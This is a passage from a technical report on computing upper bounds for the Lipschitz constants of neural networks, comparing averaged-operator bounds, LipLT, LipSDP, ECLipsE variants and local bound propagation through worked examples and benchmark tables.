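The norm of a product of weight matrices reflects cancellation between layers, which the product of their separate norms does not include. It is not a valid bound by itself, since ‖W₂W₁‖ is 1.414 for the example network, below the true constant of 2. But part of every ReLU layer acts exactly like a linear layer, and for that part we can multiply the matrices before taking the norm.

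### Splitting ReLU in half

For every number x,

ReLU(x) = ½x + ½|x|.

The two halves add up to x when x is positive and cancel when it is negative. The example network is therefore the sum of a linear map and a map that takes absolute values:

f(x) = ½ W₂W₁x + ½ W₂|W₁x|.

The linear map has constant ½‖W₂W₁‖. Taking absolute values never moves two vectors further apart, so the other map has a constant of at most ½‖W₂‖·‖W₁‖. The constant of a sum is at most the sum of the constants, which gives

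Lip(f) ≤ ½(‖W₂W₁‖ + ‖W₂‖·‖W₁‖).

For the example network, this bound is ½(1.414 + 3.236) = 2.325, which is 16% above the true constant, compared with 62% for the layer-norm product.

Rescaling the hidden neurons tightens the bound further. It leaves W₂W₁ unchanged, because the scales cancel, but lowers the product of the norms to 3.162, so the bound falls to 2.288. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) combines rescaling with averaging. In its small worked example, the product of the layer norms is 10, either method alone gives 6, and both together give 4.

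### Deeper networks and other activations

Combettes and Pesquet (2019), in *Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators*, extended this bound to any depth and many other activations. They call an activation R α-averaged if

R = (1 − α) · identity + α · Q,

where Q is some map with Lipschitz constant 1. ReLU has α = ½, with the absolute value as Q. A smaller α means that the activation is closer to linear, which gives a tighter bound. For an activation that acts on each neuron separately and never has a slope above 1, the smallest possible α is (1 − s)/2, where s is its lowest slope. The last column of the table gives the resulting bound for the example network's weights.

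| Activation | Lowest slope | α | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU with slope 0.01 below zero | 0.01 | 0.495 | 2.316 |
| ReLU, tanh, softplus | 0 | 0.5 | 2.325 |
| Swish multiplied by 10/11 | −0.09 | 0.546 | 2.409 |
| Gaussian, exp(−x²) | −0.86 | 0.929 | 3.107 |
| Sine, absolute value | −1 | 1 | 3.236 |

Ordinary Swish has slopes of up to about 1.1, so it is not averaged for any α. Combettes and Pesquet multiply it by 10/11 to bring the slope below 1, so the bound for a network with ordinary Swish must be multiplied by 1.1 for each activation layer. The method does not tighten the bound for max-pooling, because they write max-pooling as sorting the values and then keeping the largest, and sorting has α = 1.

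In a network with n weight matrices, each of the n − 1 junctions contributes either its identity part or its Q part. The identity part lets us multiply the matrices on either side together, while the Q part cuts the network at that junction. Each choice of cuts divides the network into blocks, and we multiply the norms of the blocks. For three matrices with ReLU there are four choices:

¼(‖W₃W₂W₁‖ + ‖W₃W₂‖·‖W₁‖ + ‖W₃‖·‖W₂W₁‖ + ‖W₃‖·‖W₂‖·‖W₁‖).

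For other activations, we find a choice's weight by multiplying a factor of α for each cut junction and 1 − α for each uncut one. The bound is therefore the average product of block norms when we cut each junction independently with probability α. It never exceeds the layer-norm product, and for activations that act on each neuron separately, it is never below the mask maximum. Combettes and Pesquet proved the theorem for Euclidean length. Pintore and Després gave a shorter proof for ReLU-like activations, and their proof works with any of the operator norms in this report.

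### Adding up the cuts

The number of ways to cut the network doubles with each added layer, so ten weight matrices give 2⁹ = 512 terms and fifty give more than 500 trillion. But the terms reuse the same norms, one for each block of consecutive matrices, and n matrices contain only n(n + 1)/2 such blocks, or 55 for ten matrices.

We can add up the terms without listing them by grouping them according to the last cut. Let Sₖ be the sum of all terms for the first k matrices, with S₀ = 1. If the last cut comes after matrix j, the final block is Wₖ…Wⱼ₊₁, and the earlier matrices contribute Sⱼ. Therefore

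Sₖ = Σ ‖Wₖ…Wⱼ₊₁‖ · Sⱼ, summed over j from 0 to k − 1,

and the bound for a ReLU network is Sₙ/2ⁿ⁻¹. Combettes and Pesquet give the same recursion for general α.

As an example, take the example network with an identity layer inserted between W₁ and W₂, which leaves the function unchanged:

- S₁ = ‖W₁‖ = 2.288
- S₂ = ‖W₁‖ + 1 × S₁ = 4.576
- S₃ = ‖W₂W₁‖ + ‖W₂‖ · S₁ + ‖W₂‖ · S₂ = 1.414 + 3.236 + 6.472 = 11.122

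Dividing by 4 gives a bound of 2.781. The extra layer has loosened it from 2.325, but it is still below the 3.236 that SeqLip and the layer-norm product both give for this network.

The recursion also makes the averaged path bound practical for deep networks. With 20 hidden layers, that bound needed about a million combinations, but there are only 231 blocks. We replace each block's norm with the matrix of absolute values of its entries, add and multiply these matrices as in the recursion, and take one ℓ₁ or ℓ∞ norm at the end. The result is never larger than the averaged path bound, by the triangle inequality.

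The block norms take more work to compute than the layer norms. Power iteration can compute them without forming the multiplied matrices, by passing a vector through all the layers of a block and back. The 55 blocks of a ten-layer network contain 220 layers in total, counting repeats, so each round takes 22 times as many multiplications as for the separate layers. The estimates again approach the norms from below, so the final number isn't a proven bound.

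For convolutions with zero padding, the method of computing a circular norm on a slightly larger image doesn't carry over from a single layer to a block of several. Zero padding resets the pixels outside the image to zero before each convolution, while the circular version passes their values to the next layer.

### How much the bound can gain

Cutting every junction gives the full layer-norm product, which is one of 2ⁿ⁻¹ equally weighted terms in a ReLU network. The averaged bound is therefore at least the product divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹. Pintore and Després say that the small weight on this term drastically reduces its influence in deep networks. But the bound can still grow exponentially with depth if the product grows fast enough.

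For their x² network with six hidden layers, the averaged bound must be at least 2,049/64 ≈ 32, although the true constant was 1.984. For Scaman and Virmaux's ten-layer network, it must be at least 19,248/512 ≈ 37.6, while the steepest slope on their grid was 17.1. In the wide random networks described earlier, each added layer multiplies the product by about 2.83 and the divisor by 2, so the lower limit on the averaged bound grows by a factor of about 1.41 per layer, while the true constant barely grows.

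The theorem can tighten the bound by at most a factor of two per junction because it uses very little information about the activation. Q can be any map with constant 1, including one that turns the direction leaving one layer into the direction the next layer stretches most. An activation built from such a Q would keep at least half of the product at that junction. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so it cannot turn vectors as freely. In the earlier calculation with unrelated singular vectors, the best ReLU mask kept only 1/π of the product.

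Combettes and Pesquet measured the gain on 1,000 random networks with eight inputs, hidden layers of ten and six neurons, and three outputs. They drew the weights from a normal distribution and divided each quantity by the product of the layer norms.

| Quantity | Average share of the product | Smallest share |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged bound | 0.670 | 0.511 |
| Mask maximum | 0.453 | 0.242 |
| Linear network, ‖W₃W₂W₁‖ | 0.375 | 0.121 |

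On average, the averaged bound removed about 60% of the difference between the product and the mask maximum, but it was still 48% above the mask maximum. The linear network's norm is included only as a lower limit on the averaged bound, since no term in the average can be smaller, and is not itself a bound on the Lipschitz constant. (The paper uses the same symbol for the averaged bound and the mask maximum, but the order of the results makes clear which is meant.)

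This comparison depends on the norm. In Pintore and Després's ℓ∞ test on random networks of the same sizes, the averaged bound was more than three times the mask maximum.

### Non-negative weights

If no weight is negative, we can drop the activations and take the norm of the product of the weight matrices. Every path from an input to an output then has a non-negative weight, so paths cannot cancel each other in the Jacobian, and switching a neuron off cannot increase any of the Jacobian's entries. The Jacobian is therefore largest when every neuron is on, where it equals Wₙ…W₁.

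For a ReLU network, this gives the exact Lipschitz constant. Making all the inputs large and positive switches on every neuron that depends on them, whatever the biases are. The example network with W₂ = [1, 1] has only non-negative weights, and its true constant, √10, is the norm of W₂W₁ = [3, 1]. The averaged bound is slightly looser, at 3.199, because half of it comes from the layer-norm product.

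Combettes and Pesquet prove a more general version that permits negative weights, as long as all paths to the same output have weights of the same sign. The result is still an upper bound, but it may not be exact. In the earlier function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), both paths have weight 1, so the bound is 2, but the true constant is 1. The example network does not meet the condition, because its paths have weights of 2, −1 and −1.

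The activation must also act on each neuron separately. Combettes and Pesquet give a counterexample with two positive 2 × 2 matrices and an activation that mixes the neurons by rotating and reflecting the vector, applying tanh to each coordinate, and then reversing the rotation and reflection. The norm of the multiplied matrices is 54.72, but they found two nearby inputs whose outputs were 58.18 times as far apart as the inputs. The averaged bound does not require the activation to act on each neuron separately. It gives 60.50 for this example, compared with 66.29 for the product of the layer norms.

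When the signs are mixed, the path bound from the section on vector norms still applies, and Combettes and Pesquet also prove it for the ℓ₂ norm. It gives 3.162 for the example network. In ℓ₂, however, the path bound can exceed the layer-norm product. Pintore and Després give the matrix [[1, 1], [−1, 1]], whose spectral norm rises from 1.414 to 2 when the minus sign is removed.

### LipLT

*Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues, 2023) derives a similar recursion in a different way. Its method, LipLT, is named after loop transformation, a control theory technique that splits a nonlinear function into a linear part and a remainder.

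Suppose the activation φ has slopes between a and b. Let c = (a + b)/2 be the middle of this range and r = (b − a)/2 half its width. Then φ(y) = cy + ψ(y), where the remainder ψ has Lipschitz constant r. The derivation below is for a plain network without biases.

1. Let yₖ be the output of matrix Wₖ, before any activation. Then yₖ = cWₖyₖ₋₁ + Wₖψ(yₖ₋₁).
2. Replace yₖ₋₁ in the linear term with the same formula one layer down, and continue to the input. This leaves one purely linear term, cᵏ⁻¹Wₖ…W₁x, and one term cᵏ⁻¹⁻ʲWₖ…Wⱼ₊₁ψ(yⱼ) for each earlier activation j.
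3. Let Tⱼ be a bound on how fast yⱼ can change with the input. Adding up the constants of all the terms gives

Tₖ = cᵏ⁻¹‖Wₖ…W₁‖ + r Σ cᵏ⁻¹⁻ʲ‖Wₖ…Wⱼ₊₁‖ · Tⱼ, summed over j from 1 to k − 1.

The recursion starts from T₁ = ‖W₁‖, and Tₙ is the bound for the whole network.

For ReLU, c and r are both ½. Multiplying the formula by 2ᵏ⁻¹ and writing Sₖ for 2ᵏ⁻¹Tₖ turns it into the recursion for the averaged bound. LipLT and the averaged bound therefore give the same number for a plain ReLU network. They also agree for other activations whose lowest slope is 0, if we first scale the activation so that its highest slope is 1. LipLT handles the scale automatically. If the example network had sigmoids, whose slopes lie between 0 and ¼, LipLT would give 0.581, compared with 0.809 for the layer-norm product.

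Fazlyab and colleagues also prove that, for one hidden layer, the middle of the slope range is the best place to split. For ReLU, splitting off γx instead of ½x changes the bound to γ‖W₂W₁‖ + max(γ, 1 − γ)‖W₂‖·‖W₁‖ for γ between 0 and 1. The bound falls until γ reaches ½, then rises. A diagonal matrix can tighten the Euclidean bound further. For a plain network with one hidden layer, this amounts to rescaling the neurons.

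LipLT's main advance is practical. It covers layers with a linear bypass around the activation, and its code computes many block norms in parallel on a GPU. The number of norms grows with the square of the depth, but the running time grows only linearly, which is fast enough to compute the bound during training. The table compares bounds on the difference between any two outputs for three trained convolutional networks. The last column gives the largest ratio that the limit of 2ⁿ⁻¹ allows.

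| Dataset | Weight layers | Layer-norm product | LipLT | Ratio | Largest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7 | 2,760 | 420 | 6.6 | 64 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 140 | 23.4 | 6.0 | 128 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 10 | 2,057 | 60.4 | 34 | 512 |

These ratios may be higher than for ordinary networks, because the training penalized large LipLT bounds rather than large layer-norm products. Fazlyab and colleagues compute the norms by power iteration, so the bounds are guaranteed only if the iteration has converged. Still, on the MNIST network, LipLT certified 63% of test images against changes of length 1.58, while the layer-norm product certified barely 1%.

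### Bounding blocks exactly

We can also use several layers together by dividing the network into blocks, computing the mask maximum of each block, and multiplying the results. This helps only if the calculation inside each block is tighter than the averaged bound, because separating two blocks means cutting the junction between them with probability 1 instead of ½, which can only raise the averaged bound.

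The best place to separate blocks is at a layer with very few neurons. At a layer with a single neuron, the separation loses nothing, because there is only one direction and the mask maxima of the two sides multiply exactly. For example, apply ReLU to the output of the example network, and feed the result t into a second small network, ReLU(2t) − ReLU(t). The mask maximum is 2 for each part, so the block product is 4. The averaged bound for the whole network is 4.84, and the layer-norm product is 10.2. The blocks require 4 + 4 masks, while a search over all five hidden neurons at once would require 32. (The true constant is 2, because t is never negative and the second network then returns t unchanged.)

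In networks without such narrow layers, the extra computation for larger blocks quickly outweighs the benefit. With ten weight matrices and 20 neurons in each hidden layer, blocks of two matrices cover five of the nine junctions and require about five million masks. Three blocks of three, with one matrix left over, cover six junctions and require more than three trillion masks. If each covered junction halved the bound, the larger blocks would tighten it by only one more factor of two but would require about 600,000 times as many masks.

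Exact blocks are therefore worth the computation when their hidden layers have at most about 20 neurons in total, or when the block has a structure that avoids the search. Multiplying two linear layers with no activation between them, such as average pooling followed by a convolution, into one matrix is always worthwhile because it can only lower the bound. A block with non-negative weights also requires only one norm. For wider blocks with mixed signs, a semidefinite program can give a guaranteed bound without listing masks, though it may be looser than the mask maximum.

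## How do semidefinite conditions become layer-by-layer formulas?

The layer-norm product uses only the fact that ReLU never increases a distance. ReLU also never reverses a change, so if a neuron's input changes by v, its output changes by some amount between 0 and v. This property, called slope restriction, also holds for tanh and the sigmoid. LipSDP, the semidefinite program by Fazlyab and colleagues, applies slope restriction to every neuron at once, but is too slow for deep networks. Later methods replace the semidefinite program with a small calculation for each layer.

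### One inequality per neuron

A number z lies between 0 and v if and only if

z(v − z) ≥ 0.

If the activation's slopes lie between α and β, the inequality becomes (z − αv)(βv − z) ≥ 0. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) develops similar inequalities for activations without this property.

Take a network with one hidden layer and change its input by a vector δ. The neurons' inputs change by W₁δ, their outputs by some vector z, and the network's output by W₂z. Give each neuron a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 and put the multipliers on the diagonal of a matrix Λ. Adding up the neurons' inequalities, each multiplied by 2λᵢ, gives 2zᵀΛ(W₁δ − z) ≥ 0. Now suppose that

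γ‖δ‖² − ‖W₂z‖² ≥ 2zᵀΛ(W₁δ − z) for all vectors δ and z.

For any changes the network can produce, the right side is at least 0, so ‖W₂z‖² ≤ γ‖δ‖² and √γ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. The condition is the same as requiring the matrix

[[γI, −W₁ᵀΛ], [−ΛW₁, 2Λ − W₂ᵀW₂]]

to be positive semidefinite, which means that the quadratic expression it defines is never negative. Since γ and the multipliers appear only linearly, a semidefinite program can find the smallest γ.

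We can now check by hand that multipliers of 1 and 2 prove a bound of exactly 2 for the example network, because

4(δ₁² + δ₂²) − (z₁ − z₂)² = 2z₁(2δ₁ − z₁) + 4z₂(δ₁ + δ₂ − z₂) + (z₁ + z₂ − 2δ₁)² + 2(z₂ − δ₂)² + 2δ₂².

The first two terms on the right are the neurons' inequalities with their multipliers, and the others are squares, so the right side is never negative. The output change z₁ − z₂ is therefore at most twice the length of δ.

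If both neurons must share one multiplier, the best bound is about 2.09, with a multiplier near 1.36. A shared multiplier uses only the sum of the inequalities, and that sum is equivalent to ReLU being an averaged operator with equal weights. The averaged bound in the previous section uses the same property but gives 2.325.

The multipliers also have the effect of rescaling neurons. If slopes could lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the best multipliers would give the product of the layer norms after optimal rescaling, which is 3.162 for the example network. The rest of the improvement, from 3.162 to 2, comes from ruling out negative slopes. In the MNIST test described earlier, by contrast, rescaling alone achieved about half of the semidefinite method's improvement.

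Λ must be diagonal because LipSDP-Network, which also links pairs of neurons, can give bounds below the true Lipschitz constant, as shown earlier. The inequality behind those links holds for two neurons at a single network input, but LipSDP needs it to hold for changes between two inputs. Xu and Sivaranjani (2024) conclude in *ECLipsE* that the only valid versions of LipSDP are LipSDP-Neuron, which gives each neuron its own multiplier, and LipSDP-Layer, which gives each layer one.

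### Why the full program is slow

A deeper network needs a diagonal matrix of multipliers for every hidden layer, and one large semidefinite condition contains them all. With 50 hidden layers of 80 neurons, LipSDP-Neuron has 4,000 multipliers, and the matrix in its condition has a row for each neuron and each input. Most of this matrix is zero because only neighbouring layers interact, but a solver that doesn't use this structure must still process the whole matrix repeatedly.

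Xu and Sivaranjani report that the computation for n hidden layers of m neurons each is of order n⁴m⁴, so doubling the depth takes about 16 times as much work. Splitting the network into groups of layers, as described earlier, reduces the work but loosens the bound.

### Splitting the condition by layer

Xu and Sivaranjani's method, ECLipsE, splits the large semidefinite condition into one small condition per layer. The layer-norm product passes a single number from each layer to the next, which limits the length of the change in the layer's output. ECLipsE instead passes a matrix M, which sets a different limit in each direction.

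Suppose the change y entering a layer satisfies yᵀMy ≤ ‖δ‖², where δ is still the change in the network's input. For the first layer, M is the identity. The Kuang and colleagues derivation of the next matrix takes three steps:

1. Slope restriction gives zᵀΛz ≤ zᵀΛWy for the change z leaving the activation.
2. For any vectors a and b, aᵀb ≤ aᵀMa + ¼bᵀM⁻¹b, because the difference between the two sides is a square. With a = y and b = WᵀΛz, this gives zᵀΛWy ≤ yᵀMy + ¼zᵀΛWM⁻¹WᵀΛz.
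3. Combining the two and moving the last term to the left gives zᵀM′z ≤ yᵀMy ≤ ‖δ‖², where

M′ = Λ − ¼ΛWM⁻¹WᵀΛ.

M′ must be positive definite, meaning zᵀM′z is positive for every nonzero z. M′ then replaces M for the next layer. After the last hidden layer, the bound for the whole network is the square root of ‖WₙM⁻¹Wₙᵀ‖.

The multipliers here are 2/γ times those in the two-layer condition, so for the example network they change from 1 and 2 to ½ and 1. They give M′ = [[¼, −¼], [−¼, ½]] and W₂M′⁻¹W₂ᵀ = 4, so the bound is again 2.

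Xu and Sivaranjani prove that a set of multipliers satisfies the large condition if and only if it satisfies all the small ones, so the split does not loosen the bound. But ECLipsE fixes each layer's multipliers before moving on, choosing those that minimize ‖WM′⁻¹Wᵀ‖ for the next weight matrix W. These multipliers may not be the best for the whole network, so the final bound can be larger than LipSDP-Neuron's. With one hidden layer, the two bounds are equal.

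### ECLipsE-Fast

ECLipsE still solves a semidefinite program for each layer. ECLipsE-Fast avoids this by giving each layer a single multiplier λ, found from a formula. Let F = WM⁻¹Wᵀ and let s be its norm. Then M′ = λI − ¼λ²F, and the loosest limit that M′ sets in any direction corresponds to its smallest eigenvalue. For small enough λ, this is λ − ¼λ²s, which is largest at λ = 2/s. The resulting matrix is

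M′ = (2/s)I − F/s².

In the example network, the first layer has s = ‖W₁‖² = 5.236, and the final bound is 2.43. This is looser than the 2.09 from the best shared multiplier, because the formula for λ does not use W₂.

The eigenvalues of M′ lie between 1/s, its value in the direction that F stretches most, and 2/s, its value in any direction that F does not stretch at all. Replacing M′ with (1/s)I at every layer would give exactly the layer-norm product, so the ECLipsE-Fast bound is never larger than that product. Because no eigenvalue exceeds 2/s, the bound can be smaller by at most a factor of √2 per junction.

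In the wide random networks described earlier, each added layer multiplies the product by about 2.83. The ECLipsE-Fast bound must therefore grow by at least a factor of about 2 per layer in the long run, although the true constant barely grows. Choosing the shared multipliers better cannot prevent exponential growth, because M′ is positive definite only if λ is below 4/s, which limits the gain to a factor of 2 per junction, the same as for the averaged bound.

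The table compares the methods. The work is for n hidden layers of m neurons.

| Method | How it chooses the multipliers | Order of work | Example network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-norm product, power iteration | none needed | nm² per round | 3.236 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | one per layer, by formula | nm³ | 2.43 |
| LipSDP-Layer | one per layer, all together | not given separately | 2.09 |
| ECLipsE | one per neuron, layer by layer | nm⁴ | 2 |
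| LipSDP-Neuron | one per neuron, all together | n⁴m⁴ | 2 |

For a layer of 1,000 neurons, 100 rounds of power iteration take about 200 million multiplications. ECLipsE-Fast takes several billion, because it multiplies and inverts whole matrices.

The bound remains valid if s is underestimated in a hidden layer, as long as the estimate is more than half the true value. The formula then gives a larger λ than intended, but M′ is still positive definite, and any such M′ gives a valid bound. Power iteration is therefore safe for the hidden layers once its estimate passes this threshold. Only the last norm, ‖WₙM⁻¹Wₙᵀ‖, needs a method that never underestimates, though a strict proof must also account for rounding errors in the matrices.

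### How fast and how tight the bounds are

Xu and Sivaranjani tested 40 random networks with 2 to 100 layers and 20 to 100 neurons per layer, stopping any method that took longer than 15 minutes. With 80 neurons per layer, LipSDP-Neuron failed at 30 layers and LipSDP-Layer at 50. The running times of ECLipsE and ECLipsE-Fast grew linearly with depth, and ECLipsE-Fast was thousands of times faster than LipSDP-Layer. ECLipsE's bounds were close to LipSDP-Neuron's, and ECLipsE-Fast's were close to LipSDP-Layer's. All four methods gave bounds below the layer-norm product, and the ratio of the ECLipsE and ECLipsE-Fast bounds to that product fell as networks became deeper.

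CPLip, a program based on Combettes and Pesquet's method, gave the tightest bounds on the smaller networks but could not finish on networks with more than 20 layers. Its running time rose steeply with depth, which suggests that it lists every combination of cuts instead of using the recursion described in the previous section. LipDiff, which reformulates the semidefinite program to scale better, gave far looser bounds, between 10,000 and a million times the layer-norm product on 50-layer networks.

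For networks with 100 layers of 80 to 160 neurons each, Xu and Sivaranjani split LipSDP into groups of layers and raised the time limit to 30 minutes. ECLipsE-Fast ran faster and gave tighter bounds than LipSDP-Layer for every split. On networks with 50 layers, ECLipsE exceeded the time limit at 300 neurons per layer, while ECLipsE-Fast took 15.63 seconds at 1,000.

All the semidefinite methods gave similar bounds for MNIST networks with three layers of 100 to 400 neurons. Convolutional layers are harder to handle because both versions of ECLipsE need each layer's full matrix, which can have billions of entries.

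### Better multipliers without a solver

Any multipliers that keep M′ positive definite prove a bound, so we can try several formulas and keep the smallest result. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, by Syed and Hu, gives four formulas, each with an adjustable number c:

- **ECLipsE-SN** multiplies the ECLipsE-Fast multiplier by c, which can be anything between 0 and 2. Values above 1 loosen the limit in the direction that F stretches most but tighten it in the directions F barely stretches. For the example network, c = 1.62 gives 2.09, the best possible bound with a shared multiplier.
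- **ECLipsE-GC** gives each neuron the multiplier 2c divided by the sum of the absolute values in its row of F. For the example network, the bound is 2.37 with c = 1 and 2.02 with c = 1.65.
- **ECLipsE-GCS** also weights the entries of each row before adding them up.
- **ECLipsE-Shift** handles the diagonal of F exactly and uses a norm only for the rest.

Syed and Hu tested the formulas on the MNIST networks from the ECLipsE paper and on random networks generated with that paper's code. The random networks in the table have 100 neurons per layer.

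| Network | Fast | SN | GC | GCS | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 layers of 100 neurons | 18.79 | 17.40 | 18.23 | 17.71 | 17.32 |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 400 neurons | 19.92 | 19.04 | 21.38 | 19.92 | 18.92 |
| Random, 20 layers | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Random, 50 layers | 39.53 | 39.53 | 37.43 | 44.50 | 39.48 |
| Random, 100 layers | 74.57 | 74.57 | 67.64 | 91.33 | 74.40 |

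The improvements over ECLipsE-Fast are at most 8% on the MNIST networks and 9% on the random ones. SN gives the same bounds as ECLipsE-Fast on the random networks because Syed and Hu set c to 1 there. The value of 1.3 that worked well on MNIST made those bounds worse. GC and GCS also ran faster than ECLipsE-Fast, because adding up rows takes less time than computing a norm. Syed and Hu do not report the layer-norm product for any of these networks.

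The poor results for GCS may come from its weights. Syed and Hu suggest setting each neuron's weight to its diagonal entry in F, but their theorem allows any positive weights. If each weight is instead one divided by the square root of that entry, rescaling the neurons no longer changes the bound. On the example network, these weights produce multipliers in the ratio 1 to 2, and c = 1.71 gives almost exactly the true constant of 2.

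Rescaling can greatly change the bounds from methods with one multiplier per layer. Rescaling the example network's first neuron by 1,000 raises the layer-norm product to about 1,414 and the ECLipsE-Fast bound to about 1,000. The LipSDP-Neuron bound is still 2, because its multipliers adjust to the new scales.

### What the multipliers cannot capture

None of these bounds can be lower than the mask maximum. Replacing each neuron's activation with multiplication by a fixed slope between 0 and 1 still satisfies z(v − z) ≥ 0, so the bounds must also hold for the resulting linear network. One such network has a Lipschitz constant equal to the mask maximum, even if no input to the real network produces the maximizing mask. The earlier example ReLU(−1000 ReLU(1000x)) always outputs 0, but every semidefinite bound in this section gives it a value of at least 1,000,000.

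A neuron's bias cancels when we subtract its input at one point from its input at another, so biases never enter the condition. The earlier bias constructions therefore make these bounds loose, just as they do the product bound. For ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x), the true constant is 1, but multipliers of 1 and 1.5 in the two-layer condition prove a bound of 3. No multipliers can prove a smaller bound, because 3 is the mask maximum.

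Kuang and colleagues cite a 2026 method by Biertümpfel, Hu and Seiler that reduces some of these losses by combining a semidefinite program with an exponential-time search. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* instead restricts the inputs to a region, and its upper bounds approach the norm of the exact Jacobian as the region shrinks.

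## How much tighter is the bound when some neurons cannot switch?

If the inputs stay inside a small region, many ReLU neurons are either on for every input or off for every input. Their slopes are then known, so a bound can ignore masks that switch them. For inputs within 0.5 of the point (1, 1), this lowers the example network's bound from 3.236 to 1.414, which is the network's exact Lipschitz constant in that region.

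The local constant is the largest value of ‖J(x)‖ over the region, provided that the region is convex, as Luo and colleagues note. Balls are convex, so this holds for them.

### Finding each neuron's range

Suppose we can prove that a neuron's input, before the ReLU, stays between l and u for every network input in the region. There are three cases:

- If l is above 0, the neuron is always on and its slope is 1.
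- If u is below 0, the neuron is always off and its slope is 0.
- Otherwise the neuron is undecided, and its slope could be anything from 0 to 1.

Interval propagation is the simplest way to find l and u. It computes a range for every neuron, one layer at a time.

1. Start with a range for each network input. If every input may change by up to ε, the ranges are x₀ − ε to x₀ + ε.
2. Write the midpoints of the ranges as a vector m and their half-widths as a vector r.
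3. After the matrix W and bias b, the midpoints are Wm + b and the half-widths are |W|r, where |W| again has the absolute values of the weights.
4. Use these ranges to sort the layer's neurons into the three cases.
5. Apply ReLU to both ends of each range, and repeat from step 2 for the next layer.

For a Euclidean ball of radius ε around x₀, a simple formula gives the exact range of each first-layer neuron's input. A neuron with weight row w and bias b has input w·x₀ + b at the centre, and this value changes by at most ε times the Euclidean length of w within the ball.

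At (1, 1), both neurons of the example network have an input of 2. Their weight rows have lengths 2 and 1.414. On the ball of radius 0.5 around this point, the first neuron's input therefore stays between 1 and 3 and the second's between 1.293 and 2.707, so both neurons are always on.

Interval propagation becomes inaccurate after the first layer because it treats the neurons as if they varied independently. On this ball, it gives the example network an output range of −1.707 to 1.707, but the output there is x₁ − x₂, which stays between −0.707 and 0.707. If a neuron in the next layer added 1 to this output, interval propagation would class that neuron as undecided, although it would always be on. Each layer also multiplies the half-widths by |W|, so they can grow exponentially with depth, and almost all the later neurons in a deep network may end up undecided.

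Linear bound propagation reduces this error by recording how each neuron depends on the layer before it. An always-on neuron passes its input through unchanged. For an undecided neuron, we enclose the ReLU curve between two straight lines. We then substitute these lines backwards, from the neuron of interest to the network's input, which lets terms of opposite sign cancel. The result is an upper and a lower limit that are both linear in the input. In the example, this method gives the correct output range of −0.707 to 0.707.

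### Deleting and merging

An always-off neuron contributes nothing to any Jacobian in the region. We can delete its row from the matrix before it and its column from the matrix after it, and deleting rows or columns never increases a norm. For example, on the ball of radius 0.5 around (−1, 2), the example network's first neuron is always off. Deleting it leaves the matrices [1, 1] and [−1], whose norms multiply to 1.414, the exact local constant.

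Always-on neurons stay in the matrices, but they let us merge layers. If every neuron in a layer is decided, its mask D is the same throughout the region, so we can replace the matrices on either side with the single matrix W₂DW₁. Around (1, 1), this gives W₂W₁ = [1, −1], with norm 1.414. Multiplying the weight matrices together is exact here because no neuron can switch, although it was unsafe for the whole input space.

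If a layer has both always-on and undecided neurons, we can split only the undecided ones into a linear half and an absolute-value half, as in the averaged bound. With one hidden layer, let A be the product of the weight matrices restricted to the always-on neurons, and let V₁ and V₂ be the same matrices restricted to the undecided ones. The local constant is then at most

‖A + ½V₂V₁‖ + ½‖V₂‖·‖V₁‖.

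The table applies this formula to balls of different sizes around (1, 1).

| Radius | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | True local constant | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 | on | on | 1.414 | 1.414 |
| 1 to 1.414 | undecided | on | 1.414 | 2 |
| above 1.414 | undecided | undecided | 2 | 2.325 |

In the last row, both values equal their global counterparts. The values change at a radius of 1.414 because that is the distance from (1, 1) to the origin. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying an input by a positive number does not change its mask, so every mask that occurs anywhere also occurs arbitrarily close to the origin. The network's Lipschitz constant on any ball with the origin in its interior therefore equals its global Lipschitz constant.

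### Bounding the Jacobian's entries

We can also bound each entry of the Jacobian over the region and then take a norm, instead of multiplying the norms of the reduced matrices. Fast-Lip, by Weng and colleagues (2018), and its successor RecurJac, by Zhang and colleagues (2019), do this recursively. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, by Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), shows that RecurJac is a special case of linear bound propagation and gives tighter bounds.

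The calculation starts with the last weight matrix and works back towards the input, multiplying by a mask and a weight matrix at each layer. The undecided neurons make this difficult. For each one, let s be its slope and g the rate at which the network's output changes with the neuron's output. We need to bound gs, and both g and s can vary over the region.

If g is always positive, gs lies between 0 and g, and if g is always negative, it lies between g and 0. RecurJac uses these limits. But if g ranges from a negative number L to a positive number U, RecurJac only records that gs is between L and U, and so loses the connection to g. Shi and colleagues keep it by using two sloping lines as the limits:

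L(U − g)/(U − L) ≤ gs ≤ U(g − L)/(U − L).

For example, suppose g lies between −1 and 3. When g is 0, gs must also be 0. The sloping lines limit it to between −0.75 and 0.75, while RecurJac allows anything from −1 to 3. Averaged over the range of g, the sloping lines are half as far apart as RecurJac's limits. Shi and colleagues prove that no other pair of straight lines encloses gs more tightly.

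When there is time, branching tightens the bound further. It splits the region into the part where an undecided neuron is on and the part where that neuron is off, and bounds each part separately. The larger of the two bounds holds for the whole region. Branching then splits the part with the loosest bound in the same way, and repeats this until time runs out or no undecided neurons are left.

The tests used ℓ∞ balls around the first 100 test images of each dataset. The table gives average bounds without branching. The RecurJac values for CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet come from the paper's own implementation, because the original program could not handle networks of that size.

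| Network | Layer-norm product | RecurJac | Shi and colleagues | Product divided by their bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 fully connected layers | 3,257 | 1,091 | 688 | 4.7 |
| MNIST, 4 layers, convolutional | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,473 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers, convolutional | 1.71 million | 79,275 | 18,638 | 92 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers, convolutional | 365 million | 12.5 million | 1.05 million | 348 |
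| TinyImageNet, 4 layers, convolutional | 1.51 million | 24,032 | 4,557 | 332 |
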